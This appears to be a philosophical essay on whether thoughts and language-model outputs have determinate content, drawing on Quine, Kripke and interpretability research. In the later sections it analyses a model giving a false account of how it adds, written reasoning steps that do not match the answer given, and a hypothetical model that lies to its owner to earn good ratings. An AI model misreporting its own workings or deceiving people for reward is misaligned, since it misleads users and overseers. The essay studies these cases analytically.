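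At the other extreme, Gregory imagines two linguists who have worked on opposite sides of a village and written separate translation manuals. After they spend an evening by the campfire talking with the same villager, one believes the conversation was about religion and the other believes it was about particle physics. Indeterminacy on this scale would be alarming, but nobody has produced such a pair of manuals. A long message in a simple cipher almost never has two sensible solutions, and it would be a similar coincidence if two unrelated manuals both fit years of conversation. Quine's manuals for rabbits and their parts aren't a coincidence, because he constructs one from the other by a rule.

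Replacing plus with one of its rivals can change whether a sentence is true, whereas exchanging rabbits for rabbit parts was supposed to leave the truth or falsity of every sentence unchanged. If someone could write down two numbers with twenty billion digits each, "Their sum is greater than 5" would be true if "sum" meant plus and false if it meant quus₁. In arithmetic, indeterminacy about what a thought is about can therefore make it indeterminate whether the thought is true.

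Some thoughts may also be more determinate than others. Bennett points out that sentences have parts with their own meanings, which he thinks thoughts lack, so language may be definite where thought isn't. He adds that even someone who believes content is intrinsic to the mind can allow that some thoughts are vague.

These differences are a problem for the determinacy argument, because its premises have to concern the same degree of determinacy. If premise 1 is only the claim that Elmer is thinking about rabbits and not about religion or income tax, it is obviously true. But causes and biological functions may be enough to explain that much determinacy, so premise 2 is doubtful. If premise 1 is the claim that his thought excludes rabbit stages, or that an accountant's thought excludes quus₁, premise 2 is more plausible. But people don't find that kind of determinacy obvious before they have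 met the philosophers' examples.

### What would count as evidence?

No experiment could distinguish us from exact duplicates, since they would give the same answers. But Pautz remarks that if cognitive phenomenology is like an additional sense, some actual people might lack it, as some people can't hear. Psychologists could ask people who report no such phenomenology whether it seems obvious to them that their thoughts are about definite things. If they found it as obvious as other people do, that would be some evidence that the feeling of thinking doesn't produce the conviction. Pautz notices no such feeling and still believes that many of his thoughts are determinate, but he is only one person, and his introspection could be wrong.

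Behaviour can sometimes favour one content over another. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives a leopard alarm wants its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or only to climb a tree. If it also gave the alarm when they could use the information in some other way, the belief description would fit every case and the tree description would not. This method can't distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about rabbit stages, because no situation contains one without the other. The remaining evidence would be that one interpretation is simpler or explains more, and Quine would say that this makes it more convenient without making it true.

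Horgan and Graham would strengthen their case most by explaining how an experience makes a thought about rabbits rather than rabbit parts, since they could then say what the duplicates' thoughts lack. A follower of Quine would do best to complete a rival translation manual for a whole language, including words like "ear".

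## A language model that writes "rabbit": does it mean anything determinate?

Elmer's duplicate still sees the rabbit and feels hungry, and lacks only the feeling of thinking. A large language model may have no experiences at all. It is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks it which animal has long ears and lives in a burrow, it writes "a rabbit", and any English speaker can understand the answer. But if conscious experience is what makes our thoughts about rabbits determinate, it is unclear what could make the model's answer determinate.

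We assume here that the model isn't conscious. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls this the standard view of current AI systems, though he thinks conscious ones may well come eventually. The case doesn't depend on whether anyone could prove the assumption.

### What follows if only experience will do

The determinacy argument suggests a short inference about the model:

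1. Only conscious experience can give a state determinate content.
2. The model has no conscious experience.
3. So none of the model's states has determinate content of its own.

Engineers could train the model on more text, make it larger or connect it to a camera and a robot arm. This would change the causes and effects of its states. If the first premise is true, none of these changes would make its content determinate unless they also made the model conscious.

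A better-known argument against language models is less sweeping. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by listening in on a conversation between two people on land. In Piantadosi and Hill's retelling (*Meaning without reference in large language models*, 2022), the octopus can use the word "coconut" but couldn't pick out a coconut. A camera and some practice might solve that problem but not Quine's, because a camera pointed at a coconut is also pointed at its undetached parts.

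The four-step argument was about people, so to apply it to a language model, a defender has to add that if the physical facts about us don't fix content, the physical facts about a computer don't either. Not every phenomenal theory supports that inference.

| Version of the theory | Can the model's internal states have content? | Can its words have content? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: some intentional states get their content from experience | yes, for all the theory says | yes |
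| Moderate: all of them do, at least indirectly | only if they derive it from conscious states, presumably ours | yes, derived from us |
| Strong: all of them are conscious states | no | perhaps, as words in a book do |

Someone who accepts the weak version because of the four-step argument can't be as generous as the first row suggests, since that argument's premises leave only experience to make thoughts determinate.

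Pautz claims that creatures without experiences have no determinate beliefs, but he exempts those that belong to a community whose members do have experiences. If belonging to such a community means being the same kind of creature as its other members, a language model doesn't qualify, because other models have no experiences either. If it means taking part in a shared language, the model might qualify, and then Pautz's theory would not rule out that it has determinate beliefs.

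### Words on loan

A shopping list can mean milk and eggs even though the paper has no experiences. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's words can likewise be meaningful even if nothing in the model has the content of a thought. Grindrod doubts that training a model to predict text gives its internal states content, because a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably predict the next word just as well.

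Grindrod applies two theories of language to the words themselves. Gareth Evans distinguished the "producers" of a naming practice from its "consumers". Producers have dealt directly with the thing named, so they can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers only use the name and the information that goes with it, as everyone alive today does with the name "Aristotle". Grindrod extends the idea to other words and suggests that a language model is only ever a consumer. It has had no direct contact with rabbits, but it has stored much of what English speakers say about them.

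The other theory is Millikan's. People keep using a word because it helps speakers and hearers coordinate, and on her view a new use inherits its meaning from this history, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell "rabbit", the word's history doesn't explain the trail. Grindrod thinks it does help explain the model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people had for using the word. A program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one analyses the text too shallowly to count as sensitive to those reasons. This line is hard to draw, since even this program writes "rabbit" after "white" because people have talked about white rabbits.

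If a model borrows its words from us, its word "rabbit" is exactly as determinate as ours. If our experience rules out rabbit stages as what we mean, then the model's word excludes them too. The moderate theory allows for borrowed meaning, so this is not a counterexample to it. Nor does borrowed meaning show that anything inside the model is about rabbits, since the words on a shopping list also get their meaning from us.

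### "A bat is stuck in the window"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the model's words don't have even borrowed meaning. In their view, words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though the obvious interpretation was different. They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. Any string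 of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something must connect a speaker with one of them. The intention needn't be explicit; it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal, not the equipment, led her to speak.

The example is convincing, but the generalisation is less so. Intentions may be needed to start a linguistic convention but not to follow it, a point that Grindrod takes from Emma Borg. Suppose a station's computer assembles the announcement "The train to Bath is late" from recorded words. Nobody intended that sentence, yet it seems to be about a city and not a bathtub. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the railway's engineers intended the recordings to refer to places. But then it may also be enough that the engineers who trained the language model intended it to write English.

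The second premise depends on how language models work. A program called a tokeniser first cuts text into common strings of characters, which often aren't words or even meaningful parts of words, and gives each string a number. The model then works with a vector, or list of numbers, for each string. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" has the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so nothing in the model could give the word one meaning rather than the other.

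In today's language models, a word has a fixed vector only at the start of the process. As Grindrod explains, earlier systems kept one fixed vector for each word, but the networks behind today's models replace each word's vector, in every successive layer, with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it. "Bat" therefore ends up with a different vector in a passage about caves than in a passage about cricket. If nothing in the text favours either meaning, the model may have nothing that corresponds to Sita's intention. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that there is no fact about what "bat" means when a chatbot, asked whether any mammals can fly, answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In that example, the surrounding words would affect the vector a great deal.

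They also point out that engineers can train the same kind of network on images, proteins or brain scans, and conclude that the network cannot detect whether its vectors encode language. But a nerve cell in the visual system cannot detect that its signals come from an eye, and the person still sees. The question is whether the whole system has states with content after training or growing up.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's strongest point is that vectors, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in many ways. Having two different vectors for "bat" doesn't establish that one of them is about animals. But patterns of activity in Sita's brain can also be interpreted in many ways, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain what gives her concept its content. They describe her implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. If that kind of correspondence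 is enough to give a concept its content, researchers could look for it in a language model. If experience is also needed, the argument depends on the phenomenal theory, which they don't use.

### The photocopier

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, but say this is only because the machine preserves the meaning of the original. To show that language models are different, they imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same internal settings as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. They infer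 that a language model's outputs aren't sensitive to meaning.

A photocopier would fail this test too. It would make the same marks if the book were in English*, and the copy would then have English* meanings. A machine can pass on borrowed meaning without registering it. A better reason to distinguish the model from a photocopier is that the model writes sentences nobody has written before, so there is no earlier author whose meaning it could preserve. It could still borrow the meanings of the words and the rules for combining them, which is also how people understand a new sentence.

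Speakers of English* write the same texts as we do but mean something else by their words, so something other than the texts must explain the difference. It could be their surroundings, their brains or, on the phenomenal theory, their experiences. The example therefore shows that text alone doesn't settle meaning, but it doesn't show what does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's outputs seem meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. They call this "ersatz meaning" and say we could give it to the ant's trail too. We take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the chosen interpretation so often makes the output true. If an ant kept tracing true sentences about bats, we would stop calling it a coincidence. The obvious explanation for the model's success is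 that its sentences depend on those of people who knew about bats. That dependence is a reason to credit its words with borrowed meaning.

### Content from roles

Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that a model's internal states can have meaning of their own. They favour a theory on which a concept's meaning depends mainly on how it relates to other concepts. We would still recognise a postage stamp if it were made of glass, or if it were a scent used by intelligent ants, because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery. A language model may have captured many relations of this kind. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, the pattern of which colours resemble which.

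They think reference can be part of a concept's role but doesn't have to be. They also think researchers have to examine how a model's states relate to one another to find out what those states mean, because no one can tell from the training data.

Roles may well give a model's states some content, but they don't easily make it determinate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the word "and", which should be the easiest case because it doesn't refer to anything. An electronic "and" gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. They point out that high and low voltage could stand for many pairs of opposites, such as on and off or bright and dim. The problem remains even if we know that the voltages stand for true and false.

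| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true: true | false, false: false |
| high, low | low | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| low, high | low | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| low, low | low | false, false: false | true, true: true |

In the third column the gate computes "and", and in the fourth it computes "or". If the gate were part of a system that made assertions, we could reject an interpretation that made most of its assertions false. But that test relies on more than roles, and it doesn't settle what "rabbit" means, because Quine's second manual preserves both the truth of the speaker's sentences and the relations among "rabbit", "same" and "one".

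### Functions and natural candidates

Biological functions narrowed down what a frog's visual state represents, and training might do the same for a model. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that a model acquires a function concerning the world when people rate its answers for truth and engineers adjust it accordingly. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a model has content, since models were already impressive before that stage was added. This isn't a strong objection, because a state's function depends on what training favoured, not on how much the training improved performance. Such training is also no longer marginal. Chalmers notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has made systems that reason step by step increasingly strong at tasks such as mathematics.

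Even so, training that rewards true answers about rabbits also rewards true answers about rabbit stages. To rule out stages, a physicalist would probably have to say that rabbits are the more natural referent. If that holds for our word "rabbit", it holds for the model's too. So anyone who answers Quine this way needs a separate reason to deny that the model's content is determinate.

Pautz gives the example of Robot Karl, who has no sensory evidence. This lack is especially serious for a model that has only ever received text. Its evidence, if it has any, may be only that certain strings of characters tend to follow others. We could then interpret it as having reasonable beliefs about text and none about animals. Chalmers asks whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, and calls the question tricky. He thinks models can at least represent the structure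 of the world beyond language.

### Reading a network

Researchers with access to a language model can inspect every number in it, whereas nobody can record the activity of every cell in a person's brain. In one method, called probing, researchers collect the network's activity on many inputs and train a simple program, the probe, to detect from that activity whether some condition holds. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello from records of moves. A probe could detect from its activity which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probe would classify a black piece as white, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is evidence that the network used the information and didn't just contain it.

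A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers don't have to choose a condition in advance. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic applied this method to a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable subject, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, Claude kept writing about the bridge. Chalmers adds that other bridges could also activate this unit.

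These methods can rule out many interpretations. For example, researchers can test whether the unit responds to the bridge or just to the word "golden". They can also catch a network using the wrong feature. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses an image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves because all the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. He compares this to Quine's "gavagai", but a photograph of a wolf on grass would show which feature the classifier used. No photograph can settle Quine's case, because any photograph of a rabbit also shows a rabbit stage.

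The Othello network is a closer parallel. The rules of the game and the list of moves so far determine the colour of every piece. "There is a black piece on e4" is therefore equivalent, for the network, to some complicated statement about the list of moves. The results of probing the network and altering its activity fit both descriptions. We prefer the one about the board because it is simpler, much as we prefer rabbits to rabbit stages.

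### A log of the model's thoughts

Chalmers wants to identify not just single concepts in a system but also what it takes to be true and what its goals are, which he calls propositional interpretability. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active doesn't settle whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He proposes a "thought logger" that would list a system's attitudes as they occur, such as the goal of winning a chess game and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win it.

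Chalmers bases his approach on Lewis's interpretation of Karl, but he starts with the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis didn't regard interpreting Karl as a practical task, since nobody could have all the physical facts about him. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI because we can know nearly everything about the algorithm.

He gets from these facts to content by looking at what a state responds to and what it does. He notes that theories based on use alone often leave content indeterminate in many ways, and that philosophers increasingly combine the two. He also avoids the question of consciousness by allowing attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

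A defender of the phenomenal theory can accept all of this. A thought log written in English is a translation manual from network activity into our language. If one log lists the belief that a rabbit is near, another could list the belief that a rabbit stage is near and translate the rest of the system's states to match. We would predict the same behaviour from both. Either log could be very useful, and could help us detect a dangerous goal, even if there is no fact about which one is right.

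### One small network, 45,000 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether complete knowledge of a network leads to a single explanation of how it works. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates can compute this, so they asked which combination the network used and where in the network it was.

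They first listed all the network's circuits, meaning the parts that connect the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates that fitted the units' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

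They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching the network for places where each algorithm's intermediate steps might occur. A match counted as perfect if changing the activity there always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

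Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the number no longer clearly fell beyond four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

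These networks are all tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently. But missing data can't explain the results, since the researchers knew every connection. Either no fact makes one explanation correct, or their tests are too easy to pass. The tests do seem too easy in one respect, because removing the rest of the network shows what a circuit can do by itself, not what it contributes when the whole network is running. The researchers suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, which might rule out many of the candidates.

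Even if one explanation survived, it would describe the steps the network goes through, not what they are about. Méloux and colleagues didn't count interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, because they considered the difference trivial. That is reasonable for studying how a network works, but such a swap can turn "and" into "or", as it did with the electronic gate.

A network's activity and connections are physical facts, so if the second premise of the determinacy argument is true, they can't make the network's content determinate. If the premise is false, they might be among the facts that fix content.

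Suppose researchers gave a language model a camera and found a unit that stayed active for one particular rabbit, even while the animal was behind a bush, and a different unit for each new rabbit. Evans would take this as good reason to say the units represent whole, lasting animals. Even if they agreed with him about every number in the network, Quine would say that this only makes "rabbit" the more convenient translation, and Horgan and Graham would say that it doesn't settle the content without experience.

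## A network that adds: would indeterminacy make a practical difference?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, correctly outputs 95 when given "36 + 59". In 2025, researchers at the company traced how it does this. They used a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to divide the model's activity into recognisable units, and then followed how the units affected one another and the answer.

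Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along several parallel paths. On one, units for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a unit for a total near 92. On another, units for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a unit for a total ending in 5. The model then combined the results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers tested this account by interfering with the units. When they suppressed the units for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which ends in 8, as the sum of two numbers ending in 9 would. When they suppressed the units for the final 9, it answered 91, but by the same pattern it should have been 92, so the account is incomplete. The unit for adding a 6 to a 9 also became active in text where no sum was written. It helped the model predict that volume 36 of a certain journal appeared in 1995, and when the researchers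 swapped in the unit for adding a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers analysed its activity on this longer exchange and found the same parallel paths. The school method has no step that estimates the whole total, so the model's description of its own method seems false.

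### Three hypotheses about what it computes

The researchers charted the units' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Even a complete record of those sums doesn't show what the model would do with longer numbers. The record is consistent with the model computing addition, but also with it computing a function like Kripke's quus, which agrees with addition only up to some limit.

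A limit of ten billion digits was enough to defeat any person, but an ordinary computer can add numbers of that length, and so could a language model that is able to run programs. To be out of reach of any machine, a function has to depart from addition much later. Here are two functions to compare with plus:

- Near quus gives 5 if either number has more than 20 digits, and otherwise agrees with plus.
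- Far quus gives 5 if either number has more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits and no short name, and otherwise agrees with plus.

The observable universe has far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, so no machine could store the digits of a number on which far quus and plus differ.

| Hypothesis | 36 + 59 | Two 25-digit numbers | Two numbers beyond the far limit | Can a test tell it from plus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 95 | their sum | their sum | – |
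| Near quus | 95 | 5 | 5 | yes, with 25-digit numbers |
| Far quus | 95 | their sum | 5 | no, since nothing could process the numbers |

Until someone tries the 25-digit sum, the evidence fits both plus and near quus. But there is already a fact about what the network would answer, just as there was a fact about which twin stood in front of the camera. This is underdetermination, and so is most of what engineers worry about when they ask how a system will generalise. For example, a company that has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests in English may not know whether the model will refuse them in Welsh, but it can find out by testing the model in Welsh.

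If the engineers knew what the network would do with every input it could ever take, and how every change to its connections would alter the result, they would know whether it behaved like near quus. But nothing they had learned would favour plus over far quus. The philosophers' indeterminacy concerns what remains undetermined once all the dispositions are fixed.

### Testing a rule on longer numbers

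Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use Kripke's argument to criticise how researchers test language models. They argue that a model's training is a finite history of use, and that good results on a few new examples only make that history a little longer. They propose to test whether a model can state a general rule, apply it to new cases and keep applying it as the cases get longer.

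In one set of experiments, researchers trained small models to add numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on slightly longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
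| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with help in lining up the digits | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

These models behave rather like near quus, except that beyond the limit they give various wrong answers instead of 5. The last row shows that the limit can move. The researchers gave that model only information about which digits belonged together, with no instructions for carrying or adding a column, and it then got about a third of the longest sums right.

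Another experiment used 214 pairs of school problems. In the first problem of one pair, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a formula for her income, (a − b − c) × d, and then use it on a problem with the same structure about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. When two models from the same family, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B, solved the second problem directly, they got 91.6% and 90.2% correct. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With quantities of up to 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

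Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 in the answer at every step, so its record led to 100,000. It then gave the correct sum, 96,460, so it didn't get that answer from the steps it wrote down. This mismatch resembles the one between the parallel paths Claude uses to add and its explanation that it carried the 1.

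The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers switched off the extended reasoning that the Qwen3 models can do before answering, and they gave none of the models a calculator. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a current system with those aids can do. They do show that a model can score well on familiar problems and still fail abruptly on problems just outside that range.

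The collapse alone doesn't show that a model has learned some rule other than addition. As Barman and colleagues admit, longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numbers and whether it can apply the procedure to them. A person who tried to add two 35-digit numbers in her head would fail too, and nobody would conclude that she meant quus. The researchers answer that memory limits should make performance decline gradually, whereas these models fail abruptly. The models fail where their training examples stopped, at 15 digits for one and 30 for another, which suggests that they learned something tied to those lengths. Whether their wrong answers count as mistakes in adding is Kripke's problem about the man who kept answering 10 to "6 + 5", and a follower of teleosemantics could again reply that training rewarded correct sums.

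Kripke's puzzle makes no prediction about behaviour, although the researchers present the collapse as what it predicts. His sceptic doubts a woman who answers 125, and he would have the same doubts about a model that added perfectly at every length anyone could test. Better tests can show that a model doesn't compute near quus, but no test could show whether it computes far quus. The paper's proposals are therefore useful against underdetermination but don't reduce indeterminacy.

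### Lies, beliefs and goals

When Claude wrote that it had carried the 1, was it lying? *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that, on the standard philosophical view, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false, and lying requires a commitment to the truth of a false statement. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest errors are therefore not lies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which urges caution in research on AI "scheming", adds that a deceiver must privately represent the facts accurately.

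Nothing in the addition study suggests that Claude had an accurate representation of its own method. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation of its method is an error. Researchers would have reason to change this conclusion if they found units that tracked the parallel paths and steered the model away from mentioning them. They could look for such units without first deciding whether the model's "+" means plus or far quus.

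Whether the story is false doesn't depend on that question either. "I added the two numbers" is true on both interpretations, as long as we interpret the model's word and its calculation in the same way. "I carried the 1" is false on both, because the network has no carrying step on either interpretation. Méloux and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, because they found several incompatible explanations of the same tiny networks that all passed the same tests. Perhaps a schoolbook explanation of Claude would pass some tests too. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop demanding a single correct explanation and accept ones that let them predict and control a network. By that standard the parallel paths are still the better explanation, since the researchers could use them to choose which units to change and predict roughly what would happen.

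Quine's kind of indeterminacy makes just as little difference to whether a model is lying. Suppose a model watches a hutch through a camera. One of its internal states reliably tracks whether the hutch is empty, and the model uses that state to decide whether to order food. The hutch is empty, but the model tells the owner that there is a rabbit in it, because cheerful messages have earned it good ratings. We can interpret the model as representing that there is no rabbit and asserting that there is one, or as representing that there are no undetached rabbit parts and asserting that there are some. The statement contradicts the internal state on both interpretations, so if it is a lie on one, it is a lie on the other.

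Other uncertainties about the hutch don't cancel out like this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change in context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The cheerful message might be a line in a story. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model still sends it when someone asks plainly for the facts, or when a vet needs to know. The paper follows Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it does. By that measure, the difference between a story and a lie matters a great deal, unlike the difference between rabbits and rabbit parts, which doesn't affect our predictions.

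The same holds for goals. Chalmers notes that a system believing a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. These attitudes lead to different actions, because a system tends to do what it represents as bringing about its goals. So engineers can look for the difference, even if they could never tell the goal of starting a war from the goal of starting a war-stage.

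Some philosophers would object to calling any of these states beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that theories that define belief by dispositions, or by how well we can interpret a system, imply that a range of artificial systems could have beliefs. On Eric Schwitzgebel's view, a system without experiences can't determinately be a believer, though it can be a borderline case if it has the right dispositions. This indeterminacy differs from Quine's because it concerns whether the system believes anything, not which of several things it believes. On another theory, desires depend on pleasure, so a system that felt nothing would have no desires. That could affect how we ought to treat the system, since it would have no desires to frustrate, but it wouldn't make the system any safer.

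In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it, based on its behaviour, as having the belief. Quasi-beliefs, like the attitudes he ascribes to thermostats, don't require a mind. The term is clumsy, but even someone certain that only conscious beings can lie needs a word for a machine that registers one thing and reports another to its owner.

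In arithmetic, whether a word means plus or a rival function can determine whether a sentence is true, but even there a reader loses nothing. If a model writes, "The sum of two even numbers is always even", she can read the sentence as ordinary English and rely on it in her own calculations. This leaves open whether the model itself has a true belief that corresponds to the sentence.

### Does determinate content do anything?

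If determinate content makes so little practical difference in a machine, what difference does it make in us? Horgan and Graham's duplicates, who are supposed to lack it, give the same change in shops as we do. We ordinarily say that a woman wrote "125" because she meant plus. But if her brain would have moved her hand in the same way had she meant far quus, or nothing definite, then her meaning plus doesn't seem to explain why she wrote it.

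Something can be a fact even if it makes no difference to what happens. A coin that once belonged to Napoleon, for example, works in a slot machine just like any other coin. But a coin's history isn't supposed to explain what it does in the machine, whereas what people think is supposed to explain what they do.

Pitt offers a way for content to matter. He starts from Dretske's example of a strip made of two metals, which bends as the temperature changes and so switches a furnace on and off. The bending triggers the furnace, but an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its bending indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why its bending now controls the furnace. Dretske calls this a structuring cause.

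In Pitt's version, conscious thought takes the place of the engineer. Logic students learn that "if p, then q" counts as true whenever p is false, a rule that strikes most people as odd. At first a student has to remind herself of the rule and draw each conclusion deliberately. After enough practice, when she sees a conditional with a false first part, the thought that it is true simply occurs to her. Pitt thinks the practice has linked certain brain states, so that the ones encoding the rule and the false first part now produce one that encodes the conclusion. In his view, these brain states have no content and work by their physical properties alone, but they are linked as they are because of the content of the thoughts she rehearsed.

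He also argues that unconscious nature couldn't have done all this wiring. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, so natural selection can't have given us a detector for one property that wasn't also a detector for the other. But we can tell the two properties apart in thought, so he concludes that consciousness must have helped to program the brain.

This account leaves a large gap, which Pitt acknowledges. He doesn't explain how a conscious state could rewire a brain in virtue of its content. He compares this with the problem of how the brain produces conscious states, and says we know both things happen without understanding how. A critic could grant that practice rewires the brain and still hold that the brain activity during practice does all the rewiring.

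The triangle example also helps the physicalist more than Pitt allows. Someone thinking about angles will check a shape by counting its corners, while someone thinking about sides will count its edges. This difference in behaviour might distinguish the two contents, and a network could have it too. Plus and far quus don't differ in this way. A child who practised sums while meaning far quus would end up with the same connections in her brain as a child who meant plus. Dispositions may therefore be enough to fix content wherever it makes a practical difference on Pitt's account, leaving experience to decide only between contents that would have done the same job.

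Pitt could reply that something can be a cause even if something else would have had the same effect. One locksmith cut this key, although another would have cut it to the same shape. If the child did mean plus, her thoughts about plus may have shaped her brain, even if thoughts about far quus would have shaped it the same way. This seems right, so determinate content can have effects. But examining the key wouldn't reveal which locksmith cut it, and likewise nothing about the child's brain or her later sums is evidence that she meant plus rather than far quus.

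Pitt also denies that a computer makes inferences, even if it reliably produces the right conclusions, because its states, like the unconscious states of our own brains, have no content. But people's conscious thoughts also shaped the texts from which Claude learned to add. If that counts as structuring, the units that make a sum end in 5 when the numbers added end in 6 and 9 have much the same status as whatever in a practised adult's brain makes "15" come to mind when she sees "6 + 9".
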